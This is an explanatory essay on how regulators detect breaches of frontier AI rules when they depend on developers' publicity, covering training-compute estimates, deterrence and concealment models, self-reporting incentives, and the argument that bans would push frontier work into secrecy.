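# Detecting violations of AI rules when regulators depend on what developers publicize

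## How regulators learn of violations, and what publicity tells them

A regulator can enforce a rule only against conduct that it notices and can prove. Older fields of regulation have established ways to do both. Tax offices match returns against bank records, for example, and food inspectors visit kitchens. Rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, and regulators are still acquiring the means to enforce them. The European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law of 2025, place duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Much of what officials know about that work comes from the companies, which announce it for their own reasons. A company that breaks a rule might reveal this in a product demonstration, a research paper or a job advertisement. If it kept quiet, outsiders would have little evidence of the violation.

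The detection probability of a violation is the chance that the regulator both hears of it and can prove it. A rumour that a company has secretly trained a model alerts the regulator but does not prove the violation. The logs of the training run would be enough to prove it, but the regulator must know they exist to ask for them.

### Three kinds of signal

A city that lets residents rent their homes to tourists for at most 60 nights a year could learn of possible violations in three ways. The first is self-publicity, information that people choose to release about their own activities, such as a host's advertisement on a booking site showing a flat available every night of the year. The second is mandatory reporting, such as a yearly count of nights let that every host must file. The third is an independent channel, a source that the host does not control, such as a neighbour who calls the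 city to complain about suitcases on the stairs. The host can take down the advertisement or file a false count. It is harder for the host to stop the neighbour from calling, but the neighbour may be mistaken or may never call.

Regulators can learn about AI developers through self-publicity, mandatory reporting and independent channels. A launch post is self-publicity. Mandatory reporting includes the requirement in *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. An independent channel could be an employee who talks, an inspector, a chip supplier or a power meter. Regulators of other dangerous industries rely heavily on mandatory reporting and independent channels. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and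 Drug Administration before and during testing, and that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The nearest counterpart in AI is the European Commission's power to evaluate models itself, which it gained only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

System cards, in which developers describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, are hard to classify as voluntary or required. Companies began writing them by choice, but SB 53 now accepts one as the public report that a developer owes when it releases a new model. Part of a card therefore meets a legal duty, while the rest is voluntary and could be left out next time. Regulators also see information that the public does not. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026)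 distinguishes system cards from the private periodic reports that new laws require.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a total called the model's training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, calls this a proxy, since it counts the operations used to train a model and does not test what the model can do.

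Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a working AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. For example, a company deploys its newest model internally when it uses the model to write the company's software before any customer can buy access. SB 53 uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not oblige a developer to publish a report on the model.

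### Why developers publicize

Publicity takes staff time and gives rivals information, so a developer must get something in return. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of companies that publish research and sorts the incentives into five types: getting access to outside knowledge and resources, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting a patent strategy, building a reputation, and helping sales. Publishing can support a patent strategy because it makes it hard for rivals to patent the same idea.

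Recruitment has been an important reason for AI companies to publish research. Many researchers come from universities, where careers depend on publications, and want to keep publishing. In the interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), researchers took for granted that companies allowed publication to attract other researchers and to look up to date. One researcher's company paid a bonus for publishing. Researchers also criticised Apple for not publishing, and many saw its silence as a sign that its machine learning was not very advanced.

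*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes investors who funded startups on the strength of a single paper, and who were sometimes drawn to a company by press coverage of its research. Customers want to know what a system does before they buy it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) presents system cards as a way to tell them, and adds that the cards are not designed to disclose key strategic components.

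The value of good standing with governments is harder to document, but SB 53 offers a hint of it. The California legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frameworks for managing severe risks, and then required large developers to do so by statute, so the requirement was familiar to companies that had published early.

These audiences have little use for the facts that a rule may depend on. A customer cares whether the model can write reliable code, and a recruit cares whether the research is interesting. Hardly anyone but a competitor or a regulator needs to know how many operations went into training. So publicity tends to include a lot about capabilities and little about quantities, dates and internal procedures. When a company keeps a model for its own use, it has no customers to address and loses one of its main reasons to publicize the model.

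AI researchers disagree about whether companies will release models that can do AI research or keep them internal. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures towards disclosure: the need to earn money from new capabilities, leaks by insiders, and "a culture of boasting about capabilities". The sample is too small to settle the forecast, but it shows that some people close to the work think boasting pushes companies to disclose.

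### What a demo, a paper, a launch or a job advertisement can prove

Suppose a law requires a permit to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, and a company trains one without a permit.

A demo would show that the company had a system that could do a particular task at least once by a certain date. If the task is far beyond what other models of known size can do, an official has good reason to ask how the company managed it. But the company chose the example and may have edited the video, and viewers cannot tell how often the system fails. Most importantly, a demo does not reveal training compute, because the company might have lawfully achieved the same result with a tenth of the operations by using a better method.

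A paper can come much closer to proof, because scientific readers expect methods and numbers. It may give the size of the model, the amount of training data, and the type and number of chips. It also lists its authors, whom an investigator can interview. But the company decides what to include, and readers cannot independently check most of it. A paper may also describe an earlier or smaller model than the one that matters.

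When a company launches a model, regulators gain several independent sources of information about it. Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by outside researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Outsiders can test the model, and the release date is beyond dispute. But they are examining the finished product and can say little about how the company trained it or what the company did with it in the months before release. If the company never launches the model, regulators have none of these sources. Kwon and Casper describe the result as a circle, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

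Job advertisements are often the earliest of these signals. A company that advertises for engineers to keep a training run going across 100,000 chips has disclosed something about its plans, possibly a year before it has a model to show. The advertisement is evidence of intention at most, since the company may never fill the post or may want the engineer for several smaller runs. Intention can still matter legally, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has begun training and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

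### Exaggeration and omission

Investors and journalists reward impressive claims, so some of what developers publicize will be untrue or inflated. *Troubling Trends* criticizes a paper that described a fairly ordinary network as a "simulated brain", and a newspaper headline that credited a captioning program with "mimicking human levels of understanding". An official enforcing a rule against human-level systems would have wasted time on both claims.

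More recent claims are harder to dismiss at a glance. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Bello recounts that the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. The Fudan team was not publicizing its own products, but a regulator who reads the literature for warnings would have met the same problem. Claims can also be too numerous to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and told the website Retraction Watch that it had not confirmed roughly half the results. Most claims about what an AI system can do are harder to settle than mathematical ones, which a patient reader can verify or refute.

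Suppose, for illustration, that four of 100 developers break a rule, and three of those four boast about the forbidden work. Ten of the 96 law-abiding developers falsely claim to have done the same. The regulator sees 13 boasts, of which three are true. The list is useful because it includes most of the violators and requires only 13 inquiries, but any one boast is more likely to be false than true.

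Developers' publicity also leaves things out, and seldom at random. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. Tobacco companies likewise confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research and campaigned to cast doubt on them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that company statements need independent verification even where the law requires openness. A regulator who relies on self-publicity may well learn from a launch post about a violation that makes the company look capable, but probably not about one that makes it look careless.

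### A calculation that publicity once allowed

In July 2024 Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a long technical paper on a family of language models that it released for anyone to download. The largest, from the version called Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. Meta had trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that such a model reads. With these two figures anyone could estimate the training compute:

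training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four further operations while the training procedure works out how to correct it. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for providers, as an approximation for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Meta's model was dense. So:

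6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The Commission allows providers a 30% error margin in their estimates, and an error of that size in either direction would not have put the model on the other side of either threshold. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total, but it would have had to add more than one and a half times the compute of the original run to reach 10^26. Meta's paper also gave a figure for the original run, 3.8 × 10^25, so a reader could check it against the other two numbers. Their agreement shows that Meta was consistent, but not that it was truthful, since all three numbers came from Meta.

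Nobody caught a violator this way. The EU's duties for such models began to apply only in August 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. But the calculation shows what a regulator could do without an on-site inspection while developers still published both numbers.

If Meta had published only the parameter count or only the token count, an outsider could not have told whether the model crossed the EU threshold. A table in *UberWeb* (2026) lists openly released models trained on 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. Over that range, the formula gives between 2.4 × 10^24 and 8.7 × 10^25 for a model with 405 billion parameters, and the EU threshold lies in between. With 15.6 trillion training tokens, a model crosses the threshold at about 107 billion parameters, and Meta's model family included versions with 70 billion and 405 billion.

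Even with both numbers, a reader who does not know the model's design can get the estimate wrong. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters, and 17 trillion training tokens. The correct estimate is 1.3 × 10^24. Someone who used the total parameter count would get 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly accuse the developer of passing a threshold that the model missed by a factor of more than seven.

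The Commission offers a second method, which also starts from a number that the developer chose to publish. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model card gave 370,000 hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips. Assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

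Leading developers used to publish such numbers routinely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and training compute for OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. By 2026 outsiders were trying to infer the size of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from the models' answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates parameter counts from how much factual knowledge a model holds. Even a perfect estimate would supply only one of the two numbers. California's legislators seem to have anticipated the difficulty, because SB 53 requires a state department, in its annual review of the law's definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

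When Meta published its figures, it gained scientific credit and incurred no legal duties. Once a legal threshold applies, a regulator can use the same figures to decide whom to call. Among the hundred developers, if a few well-known penalties persuade two of the three boastful violators to keep quiet while the exaggerators carry on, the regulator sees 11 boasts, only slightly fewer than the original 13. Only one of them is true, and three of the four violators are out of sight. The question is whether enforcement discourages the publicity it depends on and, if so, what other evidence regulators can use.

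## Formal models of when violators publicize, hide or comply

Whether enforcement discourages publicity depends on what a company gains and risks by announcing its work. Economists have modelled choices of this kind since the 1960s. Under its assumptions, a model can show when a penalty would lead a company that weighs these gains and risks to stay silent, but not how many real companies decide this way.

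### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. For a company that cares only about its average profit, and that would otherwise earn nothing from the project, this comes down to one comparison. The law deters a violation when

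detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation

If a company stands to gain $300 million by breaking a rule and the regulator has a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $3 billion to deter it. If the chance is 50%, a penalty above $600 million is enough.

In this comparison, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the probability mattered more. In the theory, this is true only of offenders who like risk, while those who dislike risk respond more to the penalty.

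A high fine also costs society almost nothing because it moves money from the offender to everyone else, whereas police, judges and juries use up labour and money. A government that halves the detection probability and doubles the fine keeps the same average penalty and spends less on investigators. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, Becker's reasoning leads to a detection probability close to zero and an enormous fine. In practice, companies cannot pay more than they own, and Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when fines are so high.

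### Paying to stay hidden

In Becker's model, the government sets the detection probability and offenders cannot change it. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) lets offenders spend money to lower it, and concludes that the best fine is not always the highest possible one. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) explains why with arithmetic. Lowering the detection probability by one percentage point saves an offender $1,000 on average when the fine is $100,000, but $2,000 when the fine is $200,000. The offender is therefore willing to pay twice as much for the same reduction when the fine doubles.

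Detection avoidance is any effort or sacrifice that a violator makes to lower the probability of detection. Sanchirico's examples include bribery and the annual "shred day" allegedly held by the chip manufacturer Rambus. Lawyers also routinely advise clients not to put things in writing, so often there are no documents to destroy. But people who keep no notes forget what they agreed and have to redo work. A company that gives up publicity to avoid detection similarly fails to attract some recruits and customers. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, likewise includes lost opportunities for productive activity among the costs of avoiding a legal prohibition.

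Suppose a violator starts with a 50% chance of being detected and can buy up to 40 secrecy measures, each of which costs $5 million and lowers that chance by one percentage point. If the penalty is $100 million, each measure reduces the expected penalty by only $1 million, so the violator buys none and expects to pay $50 million. If the penalty is $1 billion, each measure reduces the expected penalty by $10 million, so the violator buys all 40 and lowers its chance of detection to 10%. It then spends $200 million on secrecy and expects to pay $100 million in penalties, so the tenfold increase in the penalty raises the expected cost of violating only sixfold, from $50 million to $300 million.

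The higher penalty still deters some violations. Companies that stood to gain between $50 million and $300 million used to violate and now comply. Sanchirico makes the general point that avoidance weakens a penalty, but raising the penalty still makes violation more costly. However, companies with more than $300 million to gain continue to violate, and the regulator's chance of catching each of them has fallen from one in two to one in ten.

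### An illustrative model with three choices

An AI developer can lower its detection probability simply by saying nothing, at the cost of the publicity it gives up. A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when this is worthwhile. The company has three options:

- If it complies, it gets 0.
- If it violates silently, it gets v − q0·F.
- If it violates publicly, it gets v + b − q1·F.

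Here v is the gain from the violation, b is the value of publicity and F is the penalty. The detection probability is q0 without publicity and q1 with it. Let v be $300 million, b $200 million and q1 90%. The table shows the company's average payoff, in millions of dollars, for different values of F and q0.

| Penalty (F) | Detection probability if silent (q0) | Comply | Violate silently | Violate publicly | Best choice |
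|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 0 | 299.9 | 499.1 | Violate publicly |
| $1 billion | 10% | 0 | 200 | −400 | Violate silently |
| $1 billion | 80% | 0 | −500 | −400 | Comply |

If the penalty is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation, this company violates the rule, announces its work and treats the likely fine as a small expense. If the penalty is $1 billion and nothing else changes, the company still violates the rule but keeps quiet, because silence costs it $200 million in publicity and saves it $800 million in expected penalties. If q0 is also raised to 80%, silence saves only $100 million, which is less than the publicity is worth. Violating the rule publicly would still lead to a heavy loss, so the company complies.

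With q0 at 10%, the company stops publicizing its violation when the penalty passes b ÷ (q1 − q0), which is $250 million. It complies only when the penalty passes v ÷ q0, which is $3 billion. If 100 identical companies face a $1 million penalty, all of them violate publicly and the regulator catches about 90. At $1 billion, all 100 still violate but hide it, and the regulator catches about 10. Officials who counted cases might wrongly conclude that the higher penalty had reduced violations. Real companies differ, and the higher penalty would stop some of them. In this model, it stops any company with less than $100 million to gain from the violation itself.

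Silence is never the company's best choice if independent detection raises q0 above q1 × v ÷ (v + b), which is 54% here. The company then violates publicly if the penalty is low and complies if it is high. If the penalty is already $1 billion, a q0 of just over 30% is enough to make the company comply. A regulator can reach such a figure only through independent channels, because the company can withhold its own announcements.

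A separate penalty for concealment is a less promising remedy. With q0 at 10% and F at $1 billion, the extra penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make silence unprofitable. A penalty that size would also raise the value of each further percentage point of secrecy from $10 million to $30 million. Sanchirico argues that punishing cover-ups encourages violators to cover up the cover-up, and that governments do better to design investigations so that efforts to conceal achieve less. For example, employees who expect prosecutors to reward cooperation have a reason to keep secret copies of documents, so ordering them to shred the originals accomplishes little. Simply making concealment harder may not help, since violators might respond by trying harder.

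Companies can also publicize selectively. Suppose the developer announces what its product can do but omits the training compute, which preserves $150 million of the value of publicity and leaves a 20% chance of detection. With a $1 billion penalty, its expected payoff would be $250 million, compared with $200 million for complete silence. Since launch posts already tend to omit such figures, developers may be more likely to respond to heavy penalties this way than by staying silent. The regulator would still see announcements but would lose the figures it needs to prove a violation.

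The model omits several factors that could change the company's choice, including reputation. If a finding against the company drove away customers worth $600 million, a violation with a $1 million fine would cost it $601 million in total, and the company would violate silently instead of publicly. A low legal maximum for fines therefore does not guarantee that violators will be open.

Uncertainty about the law has the opposite effect. A company that thinks there is only a 20% chance that a court would find a violation expects to pay a fifth of the penalty. With F at $1 billion and q0 at 10%, it would get $320 million by going public and $280 million by staying silent, so it would announce the work. Some violators may reveal themselves because they think they are within the law.

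Staff who object to a violation raise q0, and the company cannot fully control this. If 200 people know about the violation and each has an independent 0.5% chance of giving the regulator proof, the chance that at least one will is 63%. The true figure could be much lower, because colleagues share managers, loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent. Even so, a violation that needs a large team is harder to hide than one that needs a few people.

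### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A regulator can also encourage violators to report themselves by fining them less if they do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much lower the fine should be.

Suppose a silent violator faces a penalty, F, of $1 billion and a detection probability, q0, of 10%. Its expected penalty is q0 × F, or $100 million. If the regulator offers a fixed penalty, r, to anyone who confesses before an inspection, the violator will confess as long as r is no more than $100 million, so the regulator sets r at that figure or slightly below it. The discount from the full penalty is F × (1 − q0), or $900 million. The discount has to be larger when violators are harder to catch.

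In Kaplow and Shavell's model, this large discount does not encourage violations. A company considering a violation still weighs its gain against $100 million, which is now a certain penalty rather than an average one, so the same companies violate as before. The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to inspect companies that confess. If 20 of 100 companies violate and confess, a regulator that used to inspect ten companies at random can inspect eight of the 80 that reported nothing and keep the detection probability at 10%. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they know what the penalty will be.

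The regulator must keep inspecting those 80. If it stopped, q0 would fall to zero and a violator would have no reason to confess and pay even a reduced penalty. Lower penalties for self-reporting can therefore make independent detection more effective, but they cannot replace it.

A company that has confessed no longer needs to hide its work, so if the regulator lets it keep and announce the work, it also gains the $200 million of publicity. With r at $100 million, it would get $400 million by violating and confessing, twice what it would get by violating silently. Even a company with almost nothing to gain from the violation itself would profit by violating and confessing.

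Sanchirico describes a proposal by the economist Robert Innes that would correct this by setting the reduced penalty equal to everything the violator would otherwise bear, including the cost of avoiding detection. In the example, the reduced penalty would be $300 million, made up of $100 million in expected penalties and $200 million in lost publicity. The company would then do equally well by confessing or hiding, and a slightly lower penalty would lead it to confess without making violation noticeably more attractive.

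In practice the regulator does not know how well each company can hide violations. Sanchirico points out that a penalty low enough to persuade a skilled concealer to confess is too lenient for a clumsy one. Violators might also confess to a minor violation to draw attention away from a major one, which could explain why companies mostly disclosed minor violations under a US Environmental Protection Agency self-reporting programme.

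Kaplow and Shavell give further reasons why violators stay silent. The discount may be too small, or violators may underestimate their chance of getting caught. Some do not know they have broken a rule. Their example is a firm that uses a chemical without realizing it is a regulated toxic substance. A developer that miscounted its training compute would be in the same position, and no discount would prompt it to confess.

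### When silence counts as bad news

In the three-choice model, the regulator learns nothing from silence. Two papers of 1981 explain how it might learn a great deal.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers reason that someone with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more, so they assume the box is empty. If the seller says "at least six", buyers assume there are exactly six. Buyers pay only for the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so the seller does best to give the true number.

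Economists call this unraveling. If buyers assumed that every unlabelled box held the average amount, sellers with full boxes would label them to get a better price. The average for the remaining boxes would then fall, so sellers with the next fullest boxes would label theirs, and so on until only empty boxes had no label.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applies similar reasoning to "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses what to show a decision-maker. One example is a firm trying to influence its regulator. The decision-maker responds to gaps with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm can then do no better than to disclose everything.

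If this worked for AI rules, a regulator could find violators by checking which developers stayed silent. Suppose a law requires a permit for training runs above 10^26 operations, and three developers without permits have used 2 × 10^25, 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. To avoid inspection, the two lawful developers publish their figures with proof. The regulator then inspects the third, which has published nothing. In the three-choice model, q0 would rise towards q1 even without insider reports or power measurements.

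The result depends on strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, that anyone can cheaply check their statements after the sale, and that buyers know the seller is informed. In Milgrom's model, communication costs nothing, and the decision-maker can tell when someone is withholding information. These assumptions often don't hold for AI developers' announcements. For instance, readers cannot check most of the numbers in a technical paper, so a violator could publish a false figure instead of staying silent.

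Unraveling also stops if the silent party may not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and hides bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has bad results or none to report. Suppose 40 of 100 sellers know that their product is good, 40 know that it is bad, and 20 have inconclusive tests, with half of those 20 products good. The 40 with good results announce them. Of the 60 who stay silent, 10 have good products, so a buyer should put the chance that a silent seller's product is good at one in six instead of zero.

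A developer that has never tested its model for a dangerous capability has no result to disclose, like a seller whose test was inconclusive. If the regulator excuses silence from developers without results, some may decide not to run the test. Sanchirico calls this kind of avoidance "evidence non-creation". It is worse than ordinary concealment in one respect, because the developer does not learn about the danger either.

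Disclosure can also hurt lawful developers, since details of training help their rivals. A regulator that inspected every silent company would spend much of its time on companies that were only protecting trade secrets. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can lead an informed party to reveal less and can leave the decision-maker worse off. If concealment is the costly act, better outside information encourages the party to reveal more. Better independent channels might therefore lead violators who spend heavily on hiding to disclose more, while lawful developers with valuable secrets publish less. A higher q0 never does harm in the three-choice model, but it could do so here by reducing voluntary disclosure. That loss may be acceptable if the independent channel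 is good enough to catch violators on its own.

Finally, the regulator has to notice that a company is staying silent. A buyer sees the box of apples, but the regulator may not know that the company is training a large model. Even when the regulator does know, the company's silence raises suspicion but doesn't prove a violation.

Grossman asked what a disclosure law adds to a law against lying. If sellers would reveal everything anyway, it adds nothing. Where this unraveling fails, a duty to register large training runs and report their size could add a good deal. Officials would have a list of companies to question, and a registered company that did not answer would be breaking the law. Officials would still not know about a company that never registered unless an independent channel exposed it.

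## The argument that AI rules would drive frontier work into secrecy

In the three-choice model, a company breaks the rule secretly when the penalty is heavy and there is little independent detection. Some critics of AI regulation go further and argue that strict rules, by which most of them mean bans or pauses, would make AI more dangerous than it is now because frontier work would continue in secret.

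Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) is an early and detailed version of the argument. The essay supposes that the United States and many of its allies pause advanced AI research while other countries continue. Belrose expects illegal labs to appear inside the pausing countries and to rent computing power abroad to evade detection. These labs would presumably care less about safety than legal ones. The least cautious researchers would join foreign labs, some without leaving home. Enforcement would also get harder each year, because the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware that costs $1 billion when the pause begins would cost about $60 million ten years later.

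Steven Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that AI development leaves no traces like the enrichment plants, uranium shipments and seismic signals that nuclear inspectors can look for. He writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". A lab that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several places or release its models for anyone to use. Democracies would comply openly with an international agreement, but authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional.

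Critics repeated these points in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), a statement from the technology think tank ITIF, objects that China would continue development, so a ban would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* goes further and warns that "only outlaws will have" superintelligence, including North Korea, Iran and criminal groups with underground labs.

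These critics seldom set out their reasoning step by step. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Regulators depend on developers' publicity to find violations.
2. Developers can do without publicity.
3. The penalty for a violation outweighs what publicity brings.
4. Hidden work would continue at a pace comparable to that of open work.
5. Hidden work is more dangerous than open work, or harder to govern.

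A rule could make violators hard to find and still do good if it persuaded most developers to stop. Critics who say a rule would backfire therefore need to show that hidden work would be fast and dangerous as well as hard to detect.

People who make this argument also tend to mention moving abroad and going underground together, although the two affect what regulators know differently. A lab that moves to a country without the rule can publicize its work there as much as before. The first country loses jurisdiction over the lab but can still read its announcements. A lab has to hide its work only if it stays, or if it works for a government that pretends to comply with the rule. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, some miners seem to have moved abroad and others to have gone underground.

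### What regulators would lose

Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, told Canadian members of parliament that companies' research departments advertise superintelligence as their main goal. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Leahy added that their staff "go to parties and brag about building superintelligence". Leahy concluded that governments can act now because the work is no secret. A critic could accept these facts but reply that staff would stop bragging as soon as governments acted on what they said.

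Koonin's paper suggests why officials would then struggle to find other evidence. It gives the example of training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, which outsiders could not tell apart from running a weather forecast. If the developer used as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the usual formula gives about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold and about a fifteenth of California's. The example is therefore a good objection to a ban on AI research of any size, but a weaker one to rules for the largest training runs, which need far more chips and electricity.

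Governments could also develop ways to detect violations without relying on publicity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help verify a halt to such research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering. Scher acknowledges that some of them are not ready to use. Scher also expects that some rule-breakers might still publish, for example for ideological reasons, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of nuclear work. The first premise is accurate about most AI regulation today, but would be less accurate about a government that set up several of these methods before its ban took effect.

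### Reasons to publish and reasons to hide

Supporters of a ban reply that researchers generally want to publish their work and have the people around them think of it as good or at least harmless. A ban would deter many of them even if it were easy to evade, because evading it would mean giving up both. Companies also find it hard to keep impressive results to themselves. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed that one of its unreleased models had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI did not yet have a product to sell on the strength of that announcement.

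Yet developers have reasons to hide their best systems even where no rule requires them to stop. In the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts how leaders would act at the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects them to fear a public backlash and to fear that news of the system would make competitors race harder. Privately, they might also worry that someone would shut them down or slow them. As a precedent, he cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money.

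Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He predicts a longer gap for AGI, because a company could use the system internally to automate its own research and build better systems.

This supports the second premise, since a company that benefits from using a model internally can do without publicity for a while. But it also means a rule would not cause all the secrecy that followed it. If a company would hide a system for nine months without a rule and for a year with one, the rule accounts for three of those twelve months. The fear of getting shut down can also arise before any law exists, from a hearing or a draft bill.

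How long a violator can stay silent depends on who pays for the work, and developers working for a state can do without publicity most easily. Scher distinguishes secret government projects, established companies and rogue academics. A government can fund a project from taxes and recruit people who already hold security clearances, so it has little use for publicity. *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a post opposing a proposed six-month pause, notes that an established company can live on past earnings for some time. Such a company could not openly sell a forbidden model, but it might quietly use one to improve its permitted products. An academic has little money and gains more than the others from recognition.

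### Prison and publicity

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes the "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even inside a company. The criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

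Under this bill, the third premise is plainly true, because no executive would risk 20 years in prison to publish a launch post. But the same penalty would discourage the violation itself. Critics have to assume that executives who would never risk prison for a launch would risk it for a secret project. Some might, if they thought officials had almost no chance of finding out. The threat of prison would also extend to the engineers and investors, and the company would need all of them to stay quiet.

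The bill's breadth also weakens the argument that developers would respond by hiding their work. One of the six traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading labs have already built. Companies cannot hide models that millions of people use, so secrecy would be an option mainly for the next model. For existing models, they would have to withdraw them, fight the law in court, relocate, or persuade officials that the models fall outside the definition.

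Criminal liability for recklessness would give companies another reason to avoid creating evidence. An internal memo warning that a training run might produce a forbidden trait would help a prosecutor show that managers knew the risk.

Publicity can also hurt a developer that has broken no rule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post whose author expresses low confidence in it, argues that Anthropic had invited this scrutiny by loudly warning about Mythos's hacking abilities. According to the post, the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, while competitors with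 similar models faced no such order.

Other developers could reasonably have concluded that they should say less about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI still announced its unreleased model's mathematical proof three months later, so developers evidently did not decide to say nothing. But a proof is safer to publicize than skill at hacking, so the announcement is compatible with developers becoming more careful about which capabilities they mention.

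### How fast hidden work could go

Supporters of a ban have guessed how much work it would stop. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that a law against publishing better AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company. It accepts that some of the rest might form an underground network to share results, and would leave them to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher's "informal estimate" is that an international agreement would reduce effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. Both figures come from people who want AI development to stop, and neither is based on data.

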